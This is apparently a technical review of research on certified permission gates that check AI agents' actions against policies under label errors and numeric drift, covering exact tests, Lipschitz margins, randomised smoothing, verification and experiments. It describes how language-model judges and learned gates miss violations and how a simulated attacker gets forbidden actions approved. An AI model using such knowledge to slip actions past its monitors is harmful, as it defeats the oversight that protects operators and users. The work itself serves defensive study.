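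The joint case requires a wrong label and a drifting score at the same time. If both are rare and independent of each other, the combination is very rare, and a company might choose to accept the risk. The fault tests by Delattre and colleagues lend this some support. When they injected a wrong label, the numbers did not change, so a joint case in those tests would take two separate faults. But a single stale cache entry could hold both an old label and an old score, as in their payments example, and a fraudster could exploit that. They did not measure how often wrong labels and drift coincide in deployed agents, so the theorem shows that the gap exists but not how much harm it does in practice.

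Research on classifiers had already found that combined changes can be worse than separate ones. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports that an attack on an image classifier becomes stronger when it combines small changes to pixel values with spatial changes, even if the classifier is linear. But blending two kinds of pixel noise gave attackers no clear advantage over choosing the better of the two for each image. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) includes joint certificates for categorical and numerical changes to tabular data. Joint certificates are therefore not new, and Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that their technical components build on established methods. The contributions they claim are the application to authorisation, the non-composition result for policies and the measurements.

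Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that certificates based on random noise do not combine either, for a different reason. To compute such a certificate, one measures how often a classifier gives a certain answer on noisy inputs, then assumes the worst classifier consistent with that frequency. To find this worst case, one ranks the noisy inputs by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each input is with and without the attacker's change. If the noise on the labels and the noise on the numbers are independent, the joint ratio is the product of the two separate ratios. A high ratio for the labels can therefore offset a low one for the numbers, and no pair of separate cut-offs can reproduce this trade-off.

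The remedy is to compute one certificate that covers changes to both numbers and labels. In a test on census records, when no label could change, the resulting classifier was provably correct on more than 30% of cases for numerical changes up to a distance of 1.9. When two labels could change, it certified no cases beyond a distance of 0.75.

### The abstention floor

The joint gate refers the payment with a score of 0.46 to a person, even though the record may be correct. A better gate would approve the payment when the record was right and stop it when the record was wrong, but Delattre and colleagues prove that no sound gate can do this from the record alone.

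Their proof uses the worst-branch margin. For each branch, take the distance from the observed numbers to the nearest unsafe ones, and then take the smallest of these distances:

m(z, a) = min over s′ with D(s, s′) ≤ d of inf{ ‖x′ − x‖ : Safe((s′, x′), a) = 0 }.

The definition uses the infimum (inf), or greatest lower bound, because there may be no single nearest unsafe value. In the payments example, the score of 0.46 is 0.14 below the limit for a credit check and 0.06 below the limit for a sanctions screen, so the margin is 0.06.

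The theorem is that every sound gate must refuse an action whose margin m(z, a) is below ε. For such an action, some branch contains an unsafe return at a distance of less than ε, so that return belongs to the neighbourhood. The policy therefore forbids the action at an input within the budget, and a gate that allowed it would make a false allow, which a sound gate never does.

If the margin equals ε exactly, whether the gate can approve the action depends on whether the policy forbids the limit itself. The payments policy permits a score equal to the limit, so a gate can safely approve a credit check at 0.42. This case rarely matters. In 885,809 evaluations on real card transactions, Delattre and colleagues found 7 records with a margin of exactly ε.

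The share of actions a sound gate allows therefore cannot exceed the share whose margin is at least ε. This ceiling depends on the policy, the traffic and the budget, but not on how the gate works.

A more accurate judge does not help, because it would have to give different answers to identical inputs. The record (credit_check, 0.46) could stand for a true credit check with that score, which the policy permits, or for a sanctions screen with a score of 0.56, which it forbids. A rule that never reads the return has the same problem. Even an exact policy engine, which never misjudges an observed record, allows every joint-gap witness.

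More information shrinks the neighbourhood, and either of two steps would provide enough to clear the payment. If the gate confirms with the source that the record is a credit check, only the numbers remain uncertain, and the gate can approve scores up to 0.50. If it cannot confirm the label but a recent reading limits the drift to 0.05, it can approve scores up to 0.47.

Likewise, escalating to a human reviewer is useful mainly when the reviewer can find out something new, for instance by running the sanctions screen again. A reviewer who looks only at the record the gate has already read is in no better position than the gate.

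Engineers who test products against a specification face a similar problem, because every measurement has some error. A guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, JCGM (2012), describes guarded acceptance, in which the inspector sets the acceptance limit inside the specified limit. The gap between the two limits is called a guard band. In the payments example, the specified limit in the worst branch is 0.52, the acceptance limit is 0.42, and the guard band is ε. According to the guide, a guard band makes a bad item less likely to pass but a good one more likely to fail.

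A common industrial rule sets the guard band at twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement. If errors are normally distributed, an accepted item then has at most a 2.3% chance of breaching the specification. A neighbourhood certificate, by contrast, does not depend on how errors are distributed within the budget. This is useful against an adversary, but it gives a very unlikely combination of errors the same weight as a common one.

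The written policy permits some credit checks that the certified gate refuses. Those with scores above 0.50 would also fail the numbers-only check, so the joint check adds only the refusals between 0.42 and 0.50. The number of payments it affects depends on how many have scores in that range.

Delattre and colleagues tested an exact gate on real data with constructed policies. It sent 43.2% of card transactions and 53.9% of server-monitoring decisions to a person, including actions that the policy forbids even on the observed record. Joint-gap witnesses made up 3.3% and 10.9% of all decisions, respectively, so two separate checks would still send most of these cases to a person.

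### Choosing the distance

The theorems take the neighbourhood as given, but the designer has to decide which records count as close to one another.

Labels and numbers need separate budgets because a single distance treats them unequally. Machine-learning systems often encode a label as a row of zeros with a single one, so changing a label might turn [0, 1, 0] into [1, 0, 0], a straight-line distance of √2, or about 1.41. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that this jump is large and fixed, whereas a numerical change can be arbitrarily small. In the payments example, a single budget of 0.10 would never include a wrong label, and a single budget of 1.5 would include one but also let the score move across its entire range from 0 to 1.

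Counting wrong labels is also crude, because it treats every confusion as equally possible. With two sources and d = 1, each label can turn into the other, so the gate approves scores up to 0.42 under either label. The source then has no effect on the decision, although the company's policy distinguishes the two. A third source with a limit of 0.30 would lower the threshold for all three to 0.20.

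*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) uses a more flexible measure, a matrix that assigns a cost to each possible change of label. Changing A into B can have a different cost from changing B into A. If engineers can show that their cache sometimes labels a credit check as a sanctions screen but never the reverse, the gate can trust the label credit_check and approve those payments up to 0.50.

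Listing confusions that never happen can make the gate block more safe actions. In one experiment, Delattre and colleagues' gate let through 17.2% of the actions that were safe throughout the neighbourhood. Adding four unnecessary branches reduced that share to 1.2%, and adding eight reduced it to 0.2%. Leaving out a confusion that does happen is more dangerous, because the certificate then doesn't cover it.

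Numerical fields need a common scale before one ε can apply to all of them. Delattre and colleagues map bounded quantities to the range 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.10 corresponds to 10 percentage points of processor load. They put payment amounts on a logarithmic scale, where the same ε generally allows a larger dollar change for a larger payment. *CaFA* (2025), which presents an attack on classifiers of tabular data, also favours standardised distances, because the same change can take more effort in one field than another.

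When a record has several numbers, the shape of the neighbourhood also matters. Straight-line distance gives a ball. A ball of radius 0.10 allows one field to drift by 0.10, but not two fields to drift by 0.08 each, since √(0.08² + 0.08²) is about 0.113. It could therefore miss a fault in which one stale cache entry affects several fields at once, even if every field is within 0.10 of its true value. A box, which gives each field its own limit, would include that fault if each limit were 0.10. An ellipsoid is a ball stretched by a different amount for each field.

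Delattre and colleagues compared the three shapes on a policy with six numerical fields, adjusting each shape to cover about 95% of held-out faults. The gate allowed 45% of safe actions with the ball, 48% with the box and 62% with the ellipsoid. About 3.8% false allows remained with every shape, because some faults fell outside the budget. The ellipsoid probably did best because some fields drift more than others, and a ball has to be wide enough in every direction for the field that drifts most.

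Distance may be the wrong measure if the adversary has to pay to make changes. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) replaces distance with the cost of making a change, which can be an amount in dollars. This suits a fraudster who has to buy an older account or a cleaner address. Nobody pays for a label to go stale, so for that threat the designer needs to know how the software fails instead.

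Finally, a designer can exclude records that could not exist. *CaFA* uses the database's own constraints when judging whether an altered record is feasible, and a gate could use such constraints to drop branches. If every sanctions screen returns a list identifier and the observed record has none, the gate could rule out a sanctions screen as the source and approve the payment at 0.46. The constraint then becomes part of the trusted computing base, because if one screening tool omits the identifier, the gate will drop the branch in which the payment is unsafe.

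## Computing the certificate: exact tests, Lipschitz margins, smoothing and complete verification

Delattre and colleagues' gate lists every admissible combination of labels, tests all numbers within ε for each combination, and allows the action only if every combination passes. The list of labels is complete, so any uncertainty comes from the test on the numbers. There are four such tests, and the choice depends mainly on what the developer has. Exact tests suit a written policy, Lipschitz margins suit a network of a particular design, smoothing suits a model that can only be queried, and complete verification suits a small network when there is time to spare.

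### Exact tests for linear rules

Many policies compare a weighted sum of numbers with a limit. Such a rule has the form w · x ≤ b, where *x* holds the record's numbers, *w* their weights, and *b* the limit for the action and branch in question. The payments policy has one number with a weight of 1, and *b* is 0.60 or 0.52. The rule holds for every x′ within ε of *x* if and only if

w · x + ε‖w‖ ≤ b,

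where ‖w‖ is the length of *w*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Moving from x to x′ changes the weighted sum by w · (x′ − x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most ‖w‖ times the distance moved, and so at most ε‖w‖. If the test passes, then, no point in the ball breaks the rule. The point x′ = x + εw/‖w‖ reaches the maximum change, so it breaks the rule whenever the test fails.

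Suppose the policy also considered the payment amount, on a scale from 0 to 1, and required 3 × score + 4 × amount to be at most 3.0 for a credit check and 2.8 for a sanctions screen. The weight vector has length 5, so a drift of 0.10 can raise the sum by at most 0.5. A credit check with a score of 0.46 and an amount of 0.25 gives 2.38, and the worst case is 2.88, at a score of 0.52 and an amount of 0.33. This is within the credit-check limit but above the sanctions limit, so the payment goes to a person. For a box-shaped neighbourhood, the maximum increase is the sum of each field's drift limit times the size of its weight. Here that is 0.7, and even the credit-check branch would fail.

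The exact test can handle a branch with several rules joined by "and", because they all hold throughout the ball exactly when each rule holds throughout it. Rules joined by "or" are harder because one part of the ball may satisfy only the first rule and another part only the second. The policy can then permit every record in the ball although neither rule holds throughout it. Delattre and colleagues restrict the exact test to policies that have a finite list of labels and use only linear rules joined by "and" in each branch. Their software reads the policy's code and reports anything else, such as a product of two fields, as unsupported.

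The computation grows with the number of branches, rules and fields. To check their implementation, they ran 200 policies on 1,000 records each. They compared the results with those of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose engine for running written policies, which they evaluated at the worst-case points. The two agreed on all 200,000 records, and their implementation rejected all 20 unsupported policies they tried. This is good evidence that the code matches the theorem.

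### Lipschitz margins for a trained gate

Where there is no written policy, a developer can train a neural network on records marked as permitted or forbidden. The network gives each record a score h(s, x, a), and a positive score means "allow". Certifying the network over a ball requires a limit on how fast this score can fall. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving its input by a distance *r* never changes its output by more than *Lr*. It follows that

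h(s′, x′, a) ≥ h(s′, x, a) − Lε for every x′ within ε of x.

If the right-hand side is positive, the score is positive at every point of the ball. The gate therefore allows the action when h(s′, x, a) > Lε in every branch. The check takes one network evaluation per branch and no random sampling.

An ordinary network can have a very large *L*, which would make the test useless. Delattre and colleagues build their network from orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so *L* is 1 and the score must exceed 0.10.

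A network that had learned the payments policy perfectly might score a credit check as 0.60 − x and a sanctions screen as 0.52 − x. The lower of the two is then the worst-branch margin, so the gate refuses the payment at 0.46, just as the exact test would. Real networks can be wrong in either direction:

- If the network gives only half the true distance, 0.5 × (0.52 − x), the gate stops approving payments at a score of 0.32 instead of 0.42. It refuses more payments than necessary but remains sound.
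- If the network has wrongly learned a limit of 0.60 for both sources, it scores 0.14 in both branches and approves the payment. Its score does stay positive throughout the neighbourhood, so the certificate is correct, but the policy forbids the payment at some of those records.

Capping the slope also makes a network harder to fit. One remedy is to multiply the numerical fields by a factor *f* before they enter the network, so that its score can change more quickly. The constant then becomes *fL*, and with *f* = 4 the score has to exceed 0.40. This factor fixed a poor fit on the server-monitoring data. In a test with policies running in Open Policy Agent, however, factors of 4 or more led the gate to approve forbidden actions once two or more labels could be wrong. The network's certificate still held, but the network no longer matched the policy closely enough. Delattre and colleagues later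 chose *f* on half the data and checked it on the other half, which seems a sensible minimum for anyone using this method.

### Randomised smoothing for a gate one can only query

A company may buy a risk model from a vendor and know nothing about its internal structure. It can still certify the model by adding noise, using the method that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced for images in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). In each branch, the gate makes *N* copies of the record, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the numbers in each copy, and counts how many copies the model would allow. From that count it computes *p*, a lower confidence bound on the true pass rate, using the Clopper–Pearson method for proportions. It then computes

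q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The gate allows the action if *q* is at least a chosen threshold τ in every branch.

The formula assumes the most fragile model that could have produced the observed pass rate. This model allows everything on one side of a flat boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the record. If the true record is ε closer to the boundary, the distance shrinks to σΦ⁻¹(p) − ε and the pass rate falls to *q*. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about optimal statistical tests, implies that no other model with the same observed pass rate can have a pass rate below *q* at the true record. According to *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022), this is the tightest bound that can be derived from the observed pass rate alone.

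Each confidence bound can be wrong by chance. If a decision has *B* branches and a total error allowance of α, each branch gets α/B, so the probability that any bound is wrong is at most α.

Cohen and colleagues' procedure for images first uses a small sample to estimate the most common class, then certifies that class if *p* exceeds one half. A permission gate can skip the first step because only "allow" needs a certificate. Delattre and colleagues also set a stricter threshold than one half, normally τ = 0.90.

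The sample size limits what the gate can certify. Take ε = σ = 0.10, 2,000 copies per branch, eight branches and a total error allowance of 0.001, which gives each branch 0.000125. If the model allows all 2,000 copies, the lower bound is

p = 0.000125^(1/2000) ≈ 0.9955.

Then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.613, subtracting ε/σ = 1 leaves 1.613, and *q* is about 0.947. No model can get a higher *q* at this sample size. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes.

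| Copies per branch | Highest possible *q* | Can it clear τ = 0.90? | Can it clear τ = 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.9005 | Only if every copy passes | No |
| 2,000 | 0.947 | Yes, with at most six failures | No |
| 10,000 | 0.983 | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.997 | Yes | Yes |

This explains a result from Delattre and colleagues, who varied ε and τ for policies running in Open Policy Agent. With ε = 0.10 and τ = 0.95, the smoothing gate allowed none of the safe actions in any of the three domains. Their default is 2,000 copies per branch, and they give no other number for this experiment. With that many copies and eight branches per record, even a perfect model would have certified nothing. Around 2,200 copies would have made a certificate possible, provided every copy passed. At ε = 0.05 the highest possible *q* rises to 0.983, and the gate did approve some actions. In another experiment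 with only 800 copies, smoothing recovered about 1.6% of the actions that were safe throughout the neighbourhood.

Image researchers usually take far more samples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) reports that Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per image. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reduces the number needed to decide whether an input is robust at one given distance, which is the decision a permission gate has to make. It uses confidence sequences, bounds that remain valid however often one looks at the data, so a gate could stop sampling as soon as the answer was clear. The paper also gives a randomised version of the Clopper–Pearson interval that yields strictly stronger certificates.

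*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) uses the central limit theorem to study how the bound depends on the sample size, because the Clopper–Pearson bound generally has no closed formula. That is reasonable for planning, but a gate should not base its certificates on the textbook normal approximation. When every copy passes, its confidence interval has zero width and gives p = 1, which would certify any distance.

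Noise makes the gate stricter even with unlimited samples. If the model has learned the policy's boundary exactly and that boundary is flat, smoothing allows an action only when its worst-branch margin is at least ε + σΦ⁻¹(τ). At the usual settings this is 0.228, compared with 0.10 for the exact test, so the gate would approve payments only up to a score of about 0.29 instead of 0.42. Reducing σ shrinks the extra margin but increases ε/σ. With σ = 0.05 and 2,000 copies, *q* cannot exceed about 0.73, so the gate would approve nothing at τ = 0.90.

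Some models do not need sampling. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* covers models that add up many simple rules, each comparing one field with a threshold. Dynamic programming computes the exact pass rate of these models under noise, so the result has no confidence level and is not limited by sample size. Tree-based models of this general kind are common in finance, and a payments company may already have one.

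### Adding noise to the labels as well

Listing branches works because typed records have few of them, even when several labels may be wrong. With up to three wrong labels, there were 36 branches in the policy-engine tests and 256 for synthetic records with a larger vocabulary. Free text has far too many branches to list. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are 27 trillion ways to add three words to a message.

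Hybrid randomised smoothing (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) avoids the list by adding noise to labels and numbers together. In their main version, each label changes with probability β to another value chosen at random, and the numbers receive Gaussian noise as before. The gate estimates a single lower bound *p* on the pass rate and uses it for every possible change of labels.

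Write P(u | s) for the probability that noise turns the labels *s* into *u*, and γ(u) for the ratio P(u | s′) / P(u | s). To find the worst case for alternative labels s′, one first solves for the number *t* that satisfies

Σ P(u | s) · Φ(c(u)) = p, where c(u) = ε/(2σ) + (σ/ε) · log(t/γ(u)),

and then computes the worst-case pass rate

V(s′) = Σ P(u | s′) · Φ(c(u) − ε/σ).

Both sums run over all values of *u*. The left-hand side of the equation for *t* increases with *t*, so the equation has exactly one solution, which can be found by bisection. The certificate is the smallest V(s′) over all admissible labels. If the labels cannot change, γ(u) is always 1 and the result is the ordinary smoothing formula.

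For the payments record, take β = 0.25, ε = σ = 0.10 and an error allowance of 0.001. If all 2,000 noisy copies pass, V for the sanctions screen is about 0.914. Listing the two branches and drawing 2,000 copies in each gives 0.953. Hybrid smoothing with the same total of 4,000 copies gives 0.946, so listing is still slightly better. Passing is also harder under hybrid noise, because the model must allow copies with scrambled labels too.

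Delattre and colleagues conclude that adding noise to the labels is useful only when there are too many label combinations to list and the gate is a model that one can only query. The calculation above is consistent with this conclusion, which counts against using a method here from an earlier paper that Delattre also led.

Hybrid smoothing suits inputs such as text paired with images. If the noise replaces words uniformly at random, the worst case depends only on how many words the attacker changes, so one calculation covers all possible wordings. Other kinds of noise can give much weaker guarantees. If the noise masks words instead, the guarantee against *d* added words is at most βᵈ, or about 1.6% for β = 0.25 and three words.

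Delattre, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a safety filter for memes whose text and image were each harmless alone but unsafe together. Here the certificate guarantees that the filter keeps flagging an input as unsafe. On 100 examples where at least one of the compared methods could certify something, the joint certificate covered an average image change of 3.76 while also allowing one added word-piece. Smoothing the image alone covered 3.99 but gave no protection against changes to the text.

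These figures depend on a very low threshold. The filter flags a meme if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies are classified as unsafe, which makes a warning hard to suppress but probably also makes the filter flag more harmless memes. Accuracy also depends on which text is noisy. With β = 0.25 and strong image noise, it was 91% when only the added text was noisy and 33% when all the text was.

Certifying one meme took about 500 seconds on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. Almost all of that time was spent running the filter 10,000 times, and computing the formulas took less than a second. A faster variant took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes. Even 44 seconds is too slow for an agent waiting to act, though it may be acceptable for an audit.

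### Complete verification

The Lipschitz test uses one fact about a network, its maximum slope, and smoothing uses only its answers. With access to all the weights, a solver can instead search for the lowest score in the ball. The test in each branch is then

min h(s′, x′, a) > 0 over all x′ within ε of x.

This is practical for small networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. With each unit fixed as on or off, the score is a linear function of the input, and its minimum is easy to find. Mixed-integer programming represents each unit's state with a 0-or-1 variable and searches the possible patterns, discarding groups that cannot contain the minimum. If the lowest score is not positive, the solver also returns the record that produces it, which helps the developer see why the gate refused. However, the number of patterns doubles with each additional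 unit.

A verification method is complete if it finds a certificate whenever one exists. The method of Delattre and colleagues is nearly complete. Their solver accepts only flat-sided shapes, so they enclose the ball in one, and the result is exact for that shape but slightly cautious for the ball. They applied the solver to the networks they had trained for finance, site reliability engineering and operations, and it certified every action that was safe throughout the neighbourhood. On the same networks, the Lipschitz test certified 32–37% of these actions, and smoothing with 10,000 copies certified 32–34%. The Lipschitz test missed the rest because the networks' scores were too low, so training for higher scores could allow it to certify more of them.

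They used a general-purpose method because the specialised verifier α,β-CROWN was not available on their system, so their running times may overstate how long verification needs to take. Developers have other tools to choose from. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, with equal-cost hardware and standard file formats for networks and for the properties to prove. A developer who exports a gate in these formats could check it with several independent tools, so a bug in any one of them would matter less.

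### Certifying the gate or the policy

Delattre and colleagues measured the following times on one workstation. For comparison, the language model took about 2.5 seconds to generate its output.

| Test | What the certificate covers | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The written policy | Under 1 microsecond for a single limit; a median of 39 microseconds for policies with up to 12 rules |
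| Lipschitz | The trained network | 7–17 milliseconds |
| Smoothing | The model's pass rate under noise, with stated confidence | About 10 milliseconds with 2,000 copies per branch; 46–132 with 10,000 |
| Complete verification | The trained network | About 1.7 seconds |

The certificate's coverage usually matters more than the test's speed, although Delattre and colleagues reserve complete verification for offline audits. They call the exact test policy-certified because it proves that the policy itself permits the action at every record in the neighbourhood. The other three tests are gate-certified because they prove only that a learned gate would keep its answer or its pass rate. That proof applies to the policy only to the extent that the gate agrees with it, a property known as gate–policy fidelity.

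A stronger verifier does not close this gap and can expose it. In the operations domain, 0.85% of the approvals that complete verification certified were for actions that the policy forbids somewhere within the budget. The Lipschitz test certified no such approvals on the same networks, probably because the mistakes lay near the policy's limits, where the test was too conservative to certify them.

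Fidelity also depends on how many fields the gate reads. In a separate experiment with smoothing, certified approvals contained no policy violations when records had up to 50 numerical fields. With 100 fields, a small model no longer followed the policy well, and violations made up 23% of its certified approvals. Delattre and colleagues recommend giving the gate only the fields that the policy uses.

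A company whose policy consists of linear rules therefore has little reason to certify a learned gate. If the written policy is too complicated for the exact test, the company can train a gate to imitate it and check the gate against the policy on as many sample records as it likes. The case is harder when the policy exists only as past outcomes, such as which card payments turned out to be fraudulent. A certificate can prove that a gate trained on such outcomes gives a stable answer, but not that the answer is right. Delattre and colleagues trained a gate this way, and its scores ranked a fraudulent payment as riskier than a legitimate one only about 72% of the time.

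## What the tests found, and how the budget is set

Delattre and colleagues tested their gates on card payments, server monitoring, software deployment and housing rules, usually with a budget that allowed one wrong label and a numerical drift of up to 0.10. They used the policy to work out the right answer for every record. The actions fell into three groups: those the policy forbade on the record as observed, those it permitted everywhere within the budget, and those it permitted as observed but forbade somewhere within the budget. The last group includes joint-gap witnesses, which pass separate checks on labels and numbers but fail the joint check.

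The number of witnesses in a test depends heavily on how the researchers sampled the records. Among 10,000 card transactions in their natural proportions, 636 were joint-gap witnesses. A sample weighted towards records near a limit contained 2,000, and one that targeted witnesses contained 6,000. The table lists only samples with natural proportions.

| Setting | Who wrote the policy | Size of the test | Joint-gap witnesses |
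|---|---|---|---|
| Card transactions (real data) | The researchers | 10,000 records, and about 295,000 in a separate run | 6.4%, and 3.3% in the larger run |
| Processor load on cloud servers (real data) | The researchers | 6,000 records, three runs | 10.9% |
| Finance, reliability and operations rules in Open Policy Agent | The researchers | Five runs per domain | 10.7–12.2% |
| Payment regulations | The researchers, with limits from European and US rules | As few as 8 approvals in one test | 6.5–9.8% |
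| French housing rule | An outside project, from legislation | 20,000 generated applicants | 8.9% |

Delattre and colleagues report an overall range of 3.5–12%. The 3.5% comes from the French rule with a drift of only 0.03, and the larger run on card transactions falls slightly below 3.5%.

These rates also depend on the limits that policy writers choose. When the researchers widened the gap between the two limits from 0.02 to 0.30, the share of witnesses rose from 1.1% to 4.0% on card transactions and from 0.2% to 19.1% on server data. The share stopped rising once the gap exceeded ε, as the formula min(Δ, ε) predicts. These results strongly support the geometry, but a company with different limits can expect a different rate.

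### Cases that a sound gate must refuse

In the main comparison, the policy permitted 6,032 of 10,000 card-transaction records as observed but would forbid each of them after some change within the budget. Every sound gate has to refuse all 6,032. The high share suggests that the records came from the targeted sample, so the results show how gates handle such records but not how often they occur.

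| Gate | Share of such records allowed |
|---|---|
| Exact policy, on the observed record | 100% |
| Learned gate, on the observed record | 99.3% |
| Language-model judge with 32 billion parameters | 92% |
| The same judge, told the budget and asked for the worst case | 44 ± 43% |
| Lipschitz gate | 1.5 ± 0.4% |
| Exact certificate and smoothing gate | 0% |

The exact policy's result is 100% because the researchers selected only records that the policy permits as observed. The judges' results are more informative, since a judge could in principle consider the whole neighbourhood. When told the budget, the 32-billion-parameter judge allowed from none to all of these records, depending on which of three equivalent wordings the researchers used.

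A newer judge with 36 billion parameters did much better than the older one, allowing 25.8% of the records without the budget and 14 ± 22% with it. With random sampling switched off, one prompt wording led it to allow 61.7%, while the other two led it to allow none, a perfect score on these records. Delattre and colleagues conclude that a more capable judge does not replace a certificate. Their data support the narrower conclusion that a good result with one prompt does not guarantee a good result with another.

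They do not report how many safe actions the judges refused, so the low figures could partly reflect general caution. The newer model also ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, a handicap in a task that amounts to arithmetic. A judge that could run code and check every branch might well succeed, but Delattre and colleagues point out that it would then be carrying out the exact test.

Stronger models have failed a related test. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) gave nine judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, violations that can be seen only by comparing two runs of an agent. When they judged one action at a time, eight of the nine blocked nothing in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked something in three. When they were shown both runs, eight of the nine caught all 30 violations. This is a different kind of gap, but it suggests that the information a judge receives can matter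 more than its ability.

The sensitivity to wording also appears in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026). In one case, a DeepSeek model labelled an agent's behaviour safe three times in a row. The label changed to unsafe when synonyms replaced some words in the policy, and also when an exception was moved to the front.

### How much weight the zeros carry

The Lipschitz gate allowed 1.5% of the records it should have refused, but 8.2% of its approvals in that run were false allows. The percentages differ because they have different denominators. If all the false allows came from the 6,032 records, there were about 90 of them among about 1,100 approvals.

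The cause was poor gate–policy fidelity. The network had put the policy's limits in slightly the wrong places. A buyer would care more about the 8.2%, because it is the share of certified approvals that are wrong.

In most of the other tests, neither the Lipschitz gate nor the smoothing gate made any false allows. These results are stronger evidence when there are more cases. Delattre and colleagues calculated 95% upper bounds on the false-allow rate for 91 of their zero counts. The bound is about 0.02% for zero false allows in 17,200 records and 1.3% for zero in 300 episodes. For one of the payment regulations, the gate approved only 8 actions, so the bound is 32%. The exact test's guarantee doesn't depend on the number of cases, because a theorem proves that it makes no false allows and the experiments only check the code.

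The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows the gate, the policy and the budget, and searches for a record that gets a forbidden action approved. Against a learned gate without a certificate, the attacker succeeded in 1.7% of cases in finance, 4.3% in operations and 15% in reliability engineering. The rate reached 47.5% for a limit that was not in the gate's training data. The certified gate approved no forbidden actions in these tests, probably because it approves nothing close to a limit.

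### What certification costs

On naturally sampled data, the exact gate cleared 57% of card transactions and 46% of server-monitoring decisions without human review. Learned gates cleared far less, but they were tested under different policies, so the rates cannot be compared directly. The smoothing gate approved 2–9% of decisions under the payment regulations, and the Lipschitz gate approved 12–14% under the rules in Open Policy Agent. A fairer comparison uses only actions that were safe throughout the neighbourhood. On card transactions, the smoothing gate approved 20–24% of these actions, while the exact test approves all of them by design.

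Smoothing becomes even more restrictive when the guarantee has to cover a whole deployment. Its usual error allowance of 0.1% applies to each decision. In a finance test with that allowance, the smoothing gate approved 12% of the actions that were safe throughout the neighbourhood. The share fell to 3.5% when the total error probability was limited to 1% over 1,000 decisions, and to 0.5% when the same limit covered a million decisions. The Lipschitz gate approved 57–66% of such actions regardless of the deployment's length, because it involves no sampling.

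A gate that clears 2–14% of decisions leaves the rest to people. Anthropic's testers rarely refused dangerous commands, so the gate's own false-allow rate is a poor measure of how often the whole system allows them.

### Testing against real fraud

In most of the tests, the researchers wrote the policy, so they knew the right answers. One test instead took the right answers from the fraud labels that came with 3,000 held-out card transactions, 68 of them fraudulent. An attacker could alter each record within the budget.

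The smoothing gate cleared 37% of the transactions and let through 4.4% of the fraud. An ordinary learned gate let through 53.2% of the fraud when adjusted to clear the same 37% of transactions, and 92.7% at a more typical setting that cleared 80%. Delattre and colleagues describe these figures as fraud "in the autonomous tranche", but they must be percentages of all fraudulent payments, not of approved payments. The 3,000 transactions included only 68 frauds, too few to make up 53.2% of the payments approved.

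Both gates cleared the same volume of payments, so the large difference between 4.4% and 53.2% does not come from refusing more of them. The 4.4% figure is based on 3 out of 68, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 12%.

The Lipschitz gate did much worse on the same labels. It certified 72% of legitimate payments, compared with 40% for smoothing, but under attack it let through 41% of the fraud. An ordinary gate adjusted for comparison let through 47–49%, so the certificate made little difference.

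Delattre and colleagues also note that none of the payments certified under their own risk-score policy were fraudulent, compared with 2.8% of all payments in the natural sample. This is weaker evidence for the certificate, because any gate that approves only payments with very low risk scores should achieve a similar result.

### A rule from outside the laboratory

The best evidence that such policies exist outside the tests comes from OpenFisca, an open-source project that turns legislation into code. France sets income ceilings for a social-housing scheme by zone and household size, and the ceilings differ between zones by €5,029 to €34,543. Delattre and colleagues used the published code unchanged and generated 20,000 applicants, of whom 1,773 were joint-gap witnesses at a drift of 0.10. A gate that evaluated the record as observed approved all 1,773, and the exact certificate approved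 none.

As in the payments policy, a label changes the limit that applies to a number. But here the label is a fact about the applicant, whereas the payments policy depends on which tool produced the score. A database could still list the wrong zone for an applicant, but the faults the researchers studied (stale caches and confused tools) are less obviously relevant. The 8.9% is also for generated applicants, not real ones.

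The researchers then checked whether such errors have real effects in running software. One test used Marble, an open-source engine that decides whether to approve financial transactions. Marble received 100 joint-gap witnesses with an outdated source label, and it approved and stored all of them. With the certified gate in front of Marble, none of the witnesses reached it, and all 100 safe control payments went through.

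In a second test, a cluster run by Kubernetes (software that manages applications across servers) used a registry that returned an outdated, looser category for a deployment. The cluster accepted the deployment even though its true category forbade it, but the certified gate blocked it. In a third test, agents handled simulated payments and monitoring alerts over 300 episodes for each kind of attack. In the payment episodes, the witnesses led to an unsafe payment every time, both with no gate and with separate certificates for labels and numbers. The joint certificate prevented all of these payments.

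The researchers made the label stale and set the true record to the worst one within the budget. The tests therefore confirm that the error can do damage and that the gate works when connected to real software, but they don't measure how often the error occurs.

### Measuring the budget

A certificate is useful only if real errors stay within its budget. To choose the budget, Delattre and colleagues introduced faults into the software that assembles tool returns, one kind at a time and 4,000 times each. They recorded how many labels changed and how much the numbers changed.

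| Injected fault | Labels changed | Numerical drift within 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source, wrong set of rules, or outdated environment label | 1 | Always (no drift) |
| Small fluctuation when a number is read again | 0 | 99.8% |
| Different scaling of a number | 0 | 97.4% |
| Old value from a cache | 0 | About 64% |
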